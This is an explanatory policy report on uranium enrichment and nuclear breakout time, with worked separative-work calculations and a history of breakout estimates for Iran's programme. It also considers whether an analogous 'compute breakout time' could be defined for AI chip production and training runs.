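# Breakout time in uranium enrichment and a possible equivalent for AI chip production

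## Enriched uranium and AI compute: how each is produced

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon, using the centrifuges and uranium it already has. Governments have used the figure most prominently for Iran, whose enrichment plants could enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

People who work on AI policy have begun to think about computer chips in a similar way. The most capable AI models come from training runs, which are very large computations on thousands of specialised chips, and the United States restricts the sale to China of the machines that make the most advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compared this kind of computing with uranium enrichment and noted that nuclear non-proliferation policy concentrates on enrichment capacity because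 it is the main determinant of breakout time. The AI counterpart would be compute breakout time, the time a state would need to assemble enough chips for a training run of a stated size and complete that run. Judging whether such a figure makes sense requires knowing how enriched uranium and AI compute are each produced.

### From ore to weapons-grade uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. It is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.71% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

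Before uranium can be enriched, miners dig ore that may hold less than 0.2% uranium compounds, and a mill extracts from it a concentrate known as yellowcake, which is 70 to 90% uranium oxide. A conversion plant then purifies the yellowcake and turns it into uranium hexafluoride through reactions with hydrogen, hydrogen fluoride and fluorine. This compound is solid at room temperature, but modest heating makes it a gas, which is the form a centrifuge needs.

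The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary purification cannot separate them. Centrifuges use their difference in mass, which the US Department of Energy gives as one percent in *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). A centrifuge is a hollow upright cylinder that spins inside a vacuum casing. In the better designs, its wall moves at 350 metres a second or more. Heavier gas molecules collect near the wall. A slow vertical circulation carries the slightly enriched gas to one end and the slightly depleted gas to the other, and fixed scoops at each end draw them off.

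A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. In Whitaker's worked example, it takes in natural uranium at 0.71% uranium-235 and produces one stream at 0.87% and another at 0.58%. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage sends its enriched stream up to the next stage and its depleted stream back to the previous one. A cascade of eleven stages, including those that recover uranium-235 from the depleted stream, delivers a product at 2.87%. Each stage also needs many centrifuges in parallel, because a single machine handles less than two kilograms of uranium a day. Whitaker's cascade needs 7,896 centrifuges to produce 80 kg of product a day, with only 102 in the top stage because the flow decreases as the enrichment rises.

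Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3% and 5% U-235. The IAEA classes uranium below 20% U-235 as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched, and it considers highly enriched uranium usable in an explosive device without further enrichment. Weapons-grade uranium contains more than 90% U-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet that Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Highly enriched uranium also fuels naval reactors and some research reactors.

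The same centrifuges can produce any of these enrichment levels. *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a reactor-fuel cascade differs from a weapons cascade in how the machines are connected. Whitaker lists this flexibility among the commercial advantages of centrifuges, along with their quick start. A centrifuge cascade reaches steady production in about an hour, while the older gaseous diffusion plants took 10 to 40 days. Both features would also help a government that wanted weapons-grade uranium quickly.

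Engineers compare enrichment plants of different designs by how much separative work each can do. Separative work is a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium, and its unit is the separative work unit (SWU). The SWU needed for a kilogram of enriched uranium depends on the share of U-235 in the starting material, in the product and in the waste. By Whitaker's rules of thumb, starting from natural uranium, a kilogram at 3% U-235 takes about 4 SWU and a kilogram at 90% takes about 200. Smaller centrifuges deliver between 5 and 30 SWU a year, and large ones up to ten times as much. For machines of a given design, the number a plant needs rises in proportion to the separative work it must do in a year, so a count of its centrifuges is a good indication of its capacity.

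The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

Breakout time ends when the state has that much weapons-grade material, still as a gas. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says people often mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a weapon. The state would still have to convert the gas to powder, make a metal core, assemble the other components around it and fit the device to a missile or another delivery system.

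### From wafer to training run

An AI chip is made on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A chip factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer over many weeks, and the industry measures the factory's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. A factory that can print finer features can fit more transistors on a given area. In a 2026 comparison of the Chinese firm Huawei and the American firm Nvidia, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gave about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for the process behind Nvidia's newest chips and 113 million for the best process that China's leading chip factory has in mass production. Two factories with the same wafer starts can therefore produce very different amounts of computing power.

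Each wafer is cut into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some dies contain a defect, and the share that works is called the yield. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. Assuming one defect per ten square centimetres, about 51% of 665-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with about 67% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's 2025 chip used two dies of roughly the larger size, while its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two of roughly the smaller size. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change.

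Logic dies need fast access to data, so most leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. Memory makers produce HBM on separate production lines by stacking thin memory dies, a difficult process with its own yield. Connecting the stacks to the logic die takes thousands of tiny wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry, so manufacturers mount both on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. This step is called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If each of those ten parts had a 99% chance of being assembled successfully, about 90% of packages would work, and each failure would also waste the good parts in the package. "Chip" can mean a single die or the finished package, but in counts of AI chips it normally means the package.

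Finished chips are installed in servers, and servers in racks, with fast links between the chips. Nvidia sells a rack that connects 72 of its processors, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 weaker ones across 16 racks. A data centre houses many racks and supplies them with power and cooling. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, requires tens of thousands of chips working on a single job. During training, the chips pass a very large body of data through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called weights. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development.

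The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. The two connect simply:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, running at half their peak, perform about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. They would take about 230 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips would take 23 days at the same utilization, but in practice somewhat longer, because chips spend more of their time waiting for one another as their number grows. A state short of chips can partly compensate by running them for longer.

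Chips differ in processing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides each chip's rated processing power by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. By its estimates, the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 equal 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. The unit does not account for memory, software or the links between chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to fall further short of Nvidia's than the conversion suggests.

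### What a state could do and what it intends

Nuclear latency is a state's unused ability to make nuclear weapons. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat reported that participants in a 2014 workshop accepted that latency by itself reveals nothing about intentions. Many saw Japan as having a great deal of latent capability because of its nuclear fuel industry, and one argued that it had never decided to build a weapon. Another participant distinguished latency from hedging, in which a state goes beyond nuclear materials and does some of the work on the weapon itself to keep the option open.

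Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, and criticised earlier estimates. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how for nuclear weapons, and added that the world would be relying on their good intentions if they also had the fissile material. A year later Greenpeace dropped this condition and reported him as admitting that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. Political scientists scored countries on indicators such as steel output, nitric acid and car assembly. One such data set for 2001 gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher degree of latency than North Korea, which tested a weapon five years later. Sagan objected that these scores gave too little weight to enriched uranium or plutonium, one of which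 every weapons programme needs, and to the plants that make them.

A measure of latent capability in AI could go wrong in the same way. For example, a country may assemble hundreds of millions of phones but have no factory that can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Breakout time measures capability, not intent. The Arms Control Association calls it a measure of technical capacity and notes that every country has a breakout timeline. Similarly, when IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity, they consider what is technically plausible and do not judge whether the state intends to do it. Purpose is even harder to infer from chips, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next.

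### Declared plants and secret ones

A breakout estimate starts from the centrifuges and uranium stocks that outsiders know about. States under IAEA safeguards declare their nuclear material and plants, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" if they can track the declared material and equipment without a gap. In a breakout in the strict sense, the state uses these declared plants to enrich uranium for weapons and counts on finishing before anyone stops it.

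A state could also produce weapons-grade uranium in secret, which Heinonen called "sneak-out" and considered the hardest violation to detect. It might run an entire unreported chain, from its own mine to its own centrifuges, or make low-enriched uranium in an inspected plant and then move it to a smaller hidden site to finish enriching it to weapons grade. Heinonen also described a "creep-out", in which a state lets its permitted stock grow slowly past the agreed limit. Estimates based on declared centrifuges leave out hidden ones. He recalled that Russia's centrifuge programme escaped detection for years despite great intelligence efforts, and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as a surprise.

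No international inspectorate receives declarations of wafer starts or AI chip stocks, so there is hardly any distinction yet between declared and secret chips. Outsiders estimate production and stocks from company statements, press reports and teardowns of finished products. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output depends partly on how much foreign memory the company had stockpiled and how much it obtained through smuggling, and Huawei reports neither amount to anyone.

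### The missing counterparts

Sastry and colleagues compare the chain from ore to yellowcake to enriched uranium with the chain from raw materials to chips to a trained model. But they point out that uranium is the material centrifuges process, whereas chips are machines that process data. On this reading, a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The two breakout times would then start at different points, since nuclear breakout time assumes the centrifuges are already built, while compute breakout time also includes making the chips.

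Estimates of uranium breakout time use the separative work unit (SWU) for both a plant's capacity and the enrichment work required. The time runs from a starting point with known machines and stocks until the plant has enriched a significant quantity of uranium, which is the agreed amount that counts as enough. It does not include converting that uranium to metal. An equivalent estimate for AI would need its own unit, threshold, and start and end points.

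## How breakout time is calculated from separative work

To calculate breakout time, an analyst works out how much separative work a state still needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, then divides that by the separative work its centrifuges can do in a day or a year.

### The formula

Engineers call the uranium that enters a plant the feed, the enriched stream the product and the depleted stream the tails. No uranium appears or disappears on the way, so the masses balance:

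F = P + W

Here F is the mass of the feed, P that of the product and W that of the tails. The uranium-235 has to balance too:

F × x_F = P × x_P + W × x_W

where x_F, x_P and x_W are the fractions of U-235 in the feed, product and tails. Once the analyst has chosen these fractions and the amount of product, the two equations fix the amount of feed:

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

The separative work, in SWU, is then

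SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is the value function, which Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, credit to the physicist Paul Dirac. It assigns a number to a kilogram of uranium according to how much U-235 it contains. The number is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope. Separative work is therefore the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it. V has no units, so separative work comes out in kilograms. It is not a measure of energy, as Wood and colleagues point out.

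Dirac's value function V follows from the requirement that a centrifuge's separative power should not depend on the enrichment of the material passing through it, as Glaser (2008) explains in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*. A single machine changes the enrichment x by a small step proportional to x(1 − x), so the step is much smaller for natural uranium than for an even mixture of the two isotopes. For small steps, the separative work is proportional to the square of the step multiplied by the second derivative of V. The enrichment level cancels out only if that second derivative is 1/[x(1 − x)]², as it is for Dirac's function. A machine rated at 4 SWU a year can therefore, in principle, do 4 SWU a year on natural uranium or on uranium at 60%.

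### One significant quantity from natural uranium

At 90% enrichment, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235 comes to 25 / 0.9, or about 27.8 kg of uranium. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. For each kilogram of product:

- feed = (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg
- tails = 218.2 − 1 = 217.2 kg
- V(0.900) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869
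- separative work = 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Multiplying by 27.8 gives about 5,400 SWU and about 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium feed, nearly all of which ends up as tails.

The Washington Institute's 2015 fact sheet gives a commonly quoted figure of "about 5,000 SWU". It takes a significant quantity to be about 27 kg of uranium, which works out to 185 SWU per kilogram. The formula gives 185 if the tails contain about 0.33% U-235 instead of 0.3%. The fact sheet does not state its tails concentration, but a slightly smaller quantity and slightly richer tails are enough to explain the gap.

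Other published totals differ for similar reasons. A Washington Institute article used a spreadsheet built by the American physicist Richard Garwin to get 170.42 SWU per kilogram with 0.4% tails, or about 4,700 SWU for 27.8 kg. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) use about 4,000 SWU in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* because they assume that 20 kg of 90% uranium is enough for one weapon.

To convert separative work into time, Lincy and Milhollin consider a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, Iran's second-generation model, and assume that each does 4 SWU a year. The plant can do 12,000 SWU a year, so 4,000 SWU takes four months. It would need nearly five and a half months to produce the IAEA's significant quantity.

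### Enriched stock as stored work

Few analysts expect a state that already has enriched uranium to start a breakout from natural uranium. A state under inspection can openly enrich uranium to reactor grade and keep the product, and that stage takes most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Glaser therefore calls a breakout from natural uranium the less credible scenario.

His breakdown of a Pakistani plant design, apparently intended for Libya, shows how uneven the stages are. The design has four steps, and for one kilogram of 90% uranium the work divides as follows:

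| Step | Uranium fed into the step | Share of the separative work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3.5% | 311 kg | 68.2% |
| 3.5% to 20% | 32 kg | 22.6% |
| 20% to 60% | 4.6 kg | 6.8% |
| 60% to 90% | 1.5 kg | 2.4% |

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only a small share of the total separative work. By 60%, almost all the U-238 is gone, and the centrifuges have to process only about 1.5 kg of material for each kilogram of 90% uranium. Lincy and Milhollin say that over 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. On Glaser's figures, the share already done is nearly 98%.

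Separative work also adds up across steps if the tails stay the same, so a stock can be treated as storing it. Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's website about Iran, published a later version of the timetable that assumes 0.3% tails throughout and estimates that one 20 kg weapon takes about 3,893 SWU from natural uranium. The timetable also assumes that Iran's 60% stock is 54% enriched on average, because the IAEA reports only that the material is enriched "up to" 60%. By the formula, producing the 33.4 kg of this material needed for one weapon takes about 3,780 SWU. Enriching it to weapons grade takes another 112, and the two add up to the total from natural uranium.

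Lincy and Milhollin calculated Iran's breakout time as of May 2025 using the same 54% but 1% tails, which gives 33.6 kg of stock and 96 SWU per weapon. From the number of machines of each type, they estimated the capacity of the Natanz plant at about 105 SWU a day and that of the Fordow plant at about 25, for a total of 130. At that rate, enriching enough uranium for one weapon would take about 18 hours. Iran would actually have needed longer, because in Glaser's simulations a cascade of 164 machines takes one to two days to settle after a change of feed. Lincy and Milhollin estimate about a week for five weapons and less than two weeks for eight. These estimates apply to the period just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. After the strikes, according to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, the IAEA could not confirm the location or condition of the 60% stock.

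The next table applies Iran Watch's assumptions (20 kg per weapon, 0.3% tails) to each kind of stock. The times assume the May 2025 capacity of 130 SWU a day. The figure of 406 SWU comes from applying the formula to uranium at 18%, the level Iran Watch uses for material enriched "up to" 20%.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one weapon | Separative work still to do | Share of the work from natural uranium | Time at 130 SWU a day |
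|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4,485 kg | 3,893 SWU | 100% | 30 days |
| Up to 5% | 427 kg | 1,197 SWU | 31% | 9 days |
| Up to 20% | 101 kg | 406 SWU | 10% | 3 days |
| Up to 60% | 33 kg | 112 SWU | 3% | less than a day |

Breakout time therefore depends on the starting uranium as well as the number of centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project calculated that the roughly 9,000 first-generation IR-1 machines running at Natanz in October 2015 would need 6.8 months to fuel a weapon from natural uranium, but 1.6 months from the 3.5% uranium that Iran already held.

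### What moves the answer

The plant's operator can choose the tails. Leaving more U-235 in the waste saves work but uses more feed. From natural uranium, going from 0.3% to 0.4% tails cuts the work per kilogram by about 12% and raises the feed by about a third. The choice matters more when the state starts from enriched stock. Making 20 kg of 90% uranium from 3.5% material takes about 1,430 SWU with 0.3% tails and 955 SWU with 1% tails. The higher tails cut the work by a third but use about 150 kg more low-enriched uranium, which a government in a hurry with plenty of stock would presumably accept. With 60% material, using 1% tails instead of 0.3% saves 16 SWU per weapon and takes only 0.2 kg more feed.

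Centrifuges also tend to do less work than their designs allow. Glaser's model gives about 2.5 SWU a year for a machine of the IR-1 type, but the Wisconsin Project found from production data that Iran's IR-1s averaged 0.79. The IR-2m is nominally rated at 5 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assume 4, and Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, use about 3.6, based on IAEA data for machines in a cascade. At these three ratings, the 3,000-machine plant would take 3.2, 4 and 4.4 months to produce 4,000 SWU. Iran claims 10 SWU a year for its IR-6, and Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6.

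The effect of cascade arrangement is harder to put into a formula. The separative work formula gives the work of an ideal cascade, which wastes no separation because no stage mixes streams of different enrichment. Iran's cascades were set up to make reactor fuel, and Glaser compared two ways of using such cascades to make weapons-grade uranium.

In batch recycling, the operator keeps the existing pipework and feeds the product through again. In his simulation, the first pass takes 3.5% uranium to 16.3% and the second takes it to 91.1%, with three cascades on the first pass supplying one on the second. Each pass discards partly enriched tails. In cascade interconnection, the operator connects cascades in series, as in the four-step Pakistani design, and sends the tails of each back to the one below. This wastes much less, but about a third of the machines need new pipework, and Wood and colleagues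 say installing it could take several weeks or months.

| Starting material | Method | SWU per kg of weapons-grade uranium | Feed per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Batch recycling | 387 | 930 kg |
| Natural uranium | Interconnection | 165 | 280 kg |
| 3.5% uranium | Batch recycling | 45 | 90 kg |
| 3.5% uranium | Interconnection | 53.6 | 32 kg |

Starting from natural uranium, batch recycling is so wasteful that Glaser thought even several months of repiping to interconnect the cascades would be worthwhile. From 3.5% uranium, batch recycling takes slightly less separative work than interconnection, because the work that went into the discarded tails was done before the breakout, but it needs a stock nearly three times as large. Glaser concluded that limiting stocks of enriched uranium in gas form should be a priority.

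Albright and Burkhard think that simple ideal-cascade calculations seriously underestimate breakout times for a programme like Iran's. Their calculator corrects the formula with results from computer simulations that their institute ran with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. By the formula alone, producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from 3.5% stock with 1% tails takes about 1,200 SWU, or about 1.3 months for 3,000 IR-2m machines at 3.6 SWU a year each. For the same machines and the same kind of stock, their calculator gives 3.1 months, including two weeks of set-up. Without the set-up, that is about double the formula's time.

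Proponents of the two approaches had already disagreed in 2011. *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations* defended Jones's estimate, based on batch recycling, that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in two months. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) had called his calculations unreliable and kept their own estimate of six months for the Natanz plant. Jones complained that their critique was entirely qualitative. The later simulations partly answer that complaint, though they still model how Iran would run its cascades in a breakout it has never attempted. The plain formula is best read as a lower bound on breakout time, as Lincy and Milhollin say of their own figures.

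The work required is also directly proportional to the amount of uranium in a weapon. Lincy and Milhollin assume a finished core of 16 kg, the amount in a design that circulated on the nuclear black market, and raise this to 20 kg because a fifth of the material is lost in processing. They also report an estimate that a designer of medium skill could use 7 kg to produce an explosion slightly smaller than Hiroshima's. With the same losses, the plant would have to produce about 8.8 kg, which would take roughly 1,700 SWU. The 3,000 IR-2m machines would finish it in under two months instead of four.

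The IAEA uses its figure of 25 kg of U-235 to decide how often to inspect, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to treating it as the minimum for a weapon. Moore notes that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes any change expensive and political. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council to cut the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which for uranium would mean about 3 kg of U-235.

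A government may also want to know how long several weapons would take. Lincy and Milhollin assume a goal of at least five, which was Iran's own when it began weapons work. Starting from natural uranium, five weapons take five times as much separative work as one, and the 3,000 IR-2m machines in their example would need a year and eight months. With a mixed stock, later weapons take longer than early ones, because the state uses up its most enriched material and the rest needs more work. But Albright and Burkhard note that if Iran were still installing centrifuges during the breakout, the next weapon's worth would take less time than the one before, provided the stock lasted.

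Outsiders may not know exactly how enriched the stock is. Albright and Burkhard's estimate for February 2020 depended on whether uranium that the IAEA described as "up to" 4.5% enriched was near 4.5% or closer to 3.5%. At 4.5%, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon and needed about 3.5 months, including set-up. At 3.5%, it would also have had to feed in some natural uranium, and the estimate was 4.6 months.

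Some sources give the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas in the centrifuges, while others give the weight of the uranium in it, which is only about two-thirds as much. This probably explains why Lincy and Milhollin counted enough 60% uranium for eight weapons in Iran's 408.6 kg, while Iran Watch's later edition counted enough for twelve. Treating the figure as the weight of the gas gives eight weapons, and treating it as the weight of the uranium gives twelve.

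### Why the sum is possible at all

For all this disagreement, analysts can argue about breakout time in numbers because uranium enrichment has some convenient properties.

Breakout time is measured against a physical quantity, the uranium needed for one weapon. Estimates of this amount range from about 3 kg to 28 kg, depending on the designer's skill and the explosive force wanted. The amount does not increase when a state's rivals build better weapons.

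Dirac's function makes separative work independent of the enrichment level, so an analyst can add up the output of different centrifuge models in a single unit and compare the total with the work still needed to enrich any stock. Lincy and Milhollin's capacity figure of 130 SWU a day combines four types of centrifuge.

Each machine also has a fairly steady separative output, which outsiders can estimate. In Glaser's model, halving the feed to an IR-1 type machine lowers its output by less than 10%. The Arms Control Association considers the IR-1's output fairly well established after more than a decade of IAEA reports, and notes press reports that the United States has its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

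Estimating the output of newer centrifuge models takes more inference. In 2022 Iran planned to use two cascades of IR-6 machines at Fordow to make the feed for 1,044 IR-1s, which then enriched it to 20%. Lincy and Milhollin started from the IR-1s' known output, worked back to the amount of feed they would use in a year, and calculated that making that feed from natural uranium would take 2,295 SWU. Dividing this by the 348 IR-6 machines in the two cascades gave their figure of 6.6 SWU a year per machine.

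## What breakout estimates told governments about Iran, and what they missed

The United States built much of its case for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran on breakout time. Before the talks the estimate was two to three months, and American negotiators wanted at least a year. The table gives the main estimates for one weapon's worth of uranium, from 2013 to just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. They come from the Arms Control Association, Lincy and Milhollin, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

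| Date | Iran's enrichment programme | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running; about 200 kg of gas at 20% | 2–3 months |
| January 2016 to early 2019, under the deal | 5,060 IR-1s enriching; at most 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | About 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred newer machines; 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months |
| March 2022 | Enrichment to 60%, begun in April 2021 | As little as a week |
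| May 2025 | About 16,500 machines of four types at the two main plants; 408.6 kg at up to 60% | Probably less than a week |

The last estimate is the US Defense Intelligence Agency's.

### How negotiators used the estimate

In 2013 the breakout estimate was short mainly because Iran had nearly enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one weapon's worth after further enrichment. Under an interim agreement reached that year, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted its stock of that uranium, which lengthened breakout time.

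Talks on a lasting deal then centred on how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much low-enriched uranium it could keep. Both affect the breakout estimate, so negotiators could concede on one and compensate with the other. Gary Gambill, a critic of the talks, described this trade-off in a February 2015 article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). Washington had first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, but by then it was reportedly ready to accept between 4,000 and 6,500. With that many centrifuges, the estimated breakout time would be one year only if the deal also cut Iran's uranium stock or limited the centrifuges' output. Gambill cited a calculation by Albright's institute that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year.

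In April 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on the outline of a deal. RFE/RL reported that, according to an American fact sheet, the deal would ensure a breakout time of "at least one year" for ten years. The final text followed in July. It allowed Iran 6,104 installed IR-1 centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium for the first ten years, and 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% for fifteen years. Iran had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium at the time.

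A rough calculation shows why these limits give a breakout time of about a year. The 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, and enriching it has already taken about 940 of the 5,400 SWU needed for an IAEA significant quantity at 0.3% tails. If each machine does 1 SWU a year, 5,060 of them finish the remaining work in ten and a half months. At 0.8 SWU, roughly what Iran's IR-1s had averaged, they take about thirteen months. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the talks, defended the assumption of 1 SWU in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He thought Iran had little reason to hide how well its machines worked, since it wanted to build up a large stock.

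A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the breakout figure had helped quantify American goals and structure the negotiations over enrichment, and had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House, said the administration needed a one-year figure to win over Congress and American allies.

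These estimates covered only uranium, and the deal limited plutonium separately. Iran agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak to make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, to ship that plutonium abroad, and not to separate plutonium from spent fuel for fifteen years. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so the redesigned reactor would have needed more than eight years to make that much. The Arms Control Association's 2020 paper gives the IAEA's figure as 4 kg, but the agency's Safeguards Glossary lists 8 kg.

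### Why a year: time to detect, decide and act

Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Obama's National Security Council, wrote in 2022 that the one-year target was meant to leave enough time for an international response. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would first have to notice that Iran had begun a breakout. Governments would then have to agree on what they were seeing and choose a response, and the response would need time to work. Sanctions and negotiations take much longer than air strikes, so the time required depends on the response.

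Nuclear specialists use the term "timely warning" for the requirement that an alarm come early enough for someone to act on it. The IAEA plans its inspections around a narrower version of this idea. Its glossary defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and detection time as the time available to detect a step towards acquiring that material. NPEC quotes IAEA guidance that the two should roughly match. The nearer a material is to use in a weapon, the more often inspectors have to check it.

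| Material | IAEA estimate of conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months |

For these estimates, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. It leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. When Iran began to enrich uranium to 60% in April 2021, its most enriched stock moved from the last row of the table to the second, which cut the estimated time from months to weeks.

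At each inspected plant, IAEA inspectors need to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity, either over an accounting period or all at once. The agency's job is largely done once it has detected and reported a diversion. The one-year breakout target was longer than the IAEA's detection times because it also had to give governments time to respond.

Gambill doubted that the extra months were worth much. He thought the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and he did not expect diplomacy to succeed once Iran had begun a dash for a bomb. He argued that the prospect of a prompt attack might deter Iran better than that of long deliberation. Albright wanted a longer breakout time because a short one would leave military intervention as the only response. They disagreed about how Iran's leaders would behave under pressure,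 and a more accurate estimate would not have resolved that.

### From a year to a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and from July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. By mid-2020 breakout estimates ranged from three to six months, because outsiders were unsure how well Iran's newer centrifuges worked and how enriched its uranium stock was.

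Estimates after 2021 were in days, and they no longer followed Iran's progress very closely. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran would need as little as one week. A year later General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told a House hearing that it would need 10 to 15 days, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing. The Express Tribune reported that Colin Kahl, a senior Defense Department official, put it at about 12 days. Iran had kept making 60% uranium in the meantime, so the longer estimates probably reflected different assumptions rather than a slower programme.

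For most purposes the difference between 7 and 12 days hardly mattered, because neither would leave time for sanctions to work. Inspectors could still have warned governments, since they visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But they no longer had daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and governments would have had only a few days to respond.

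Even after a return to the deal, State Department officials expected the breakout estimate to be below twelve months, because Iranian engineers had learnt to run more advanced centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, explained in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout. Iran could put the machines into storage and ship out the uranium, but its engineers would still know how to run the better designs.

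### Material, weapons and intentions

Breakout time covers only the uranium. When the deal was concluded, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for the other steps to a weapon and could carry them out while it was enriching. Breakout time under the deal was also about a year. By April 2022 it was down to about a week, but a State Department official still put the remaining steps at about a year. By these estimates, a finished weapon was about as far away as it had been in 2015. Other estimates differed. Milley spoke of several months in 2023 without explaining his assumptions, and a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

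The case for concentrating on uranium anyway is that outsiders can observe enrichment best. Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran could make a weapon's other components at the same time and on a laboratory scale, which would be hard to detect. The Arms Control Association agrees that the steps after enrichment are easier to hide. In mid-2024 US intelligence dropped its longstanding statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device, although a public assessment in 2025 still said that Iran was not building a weapon.

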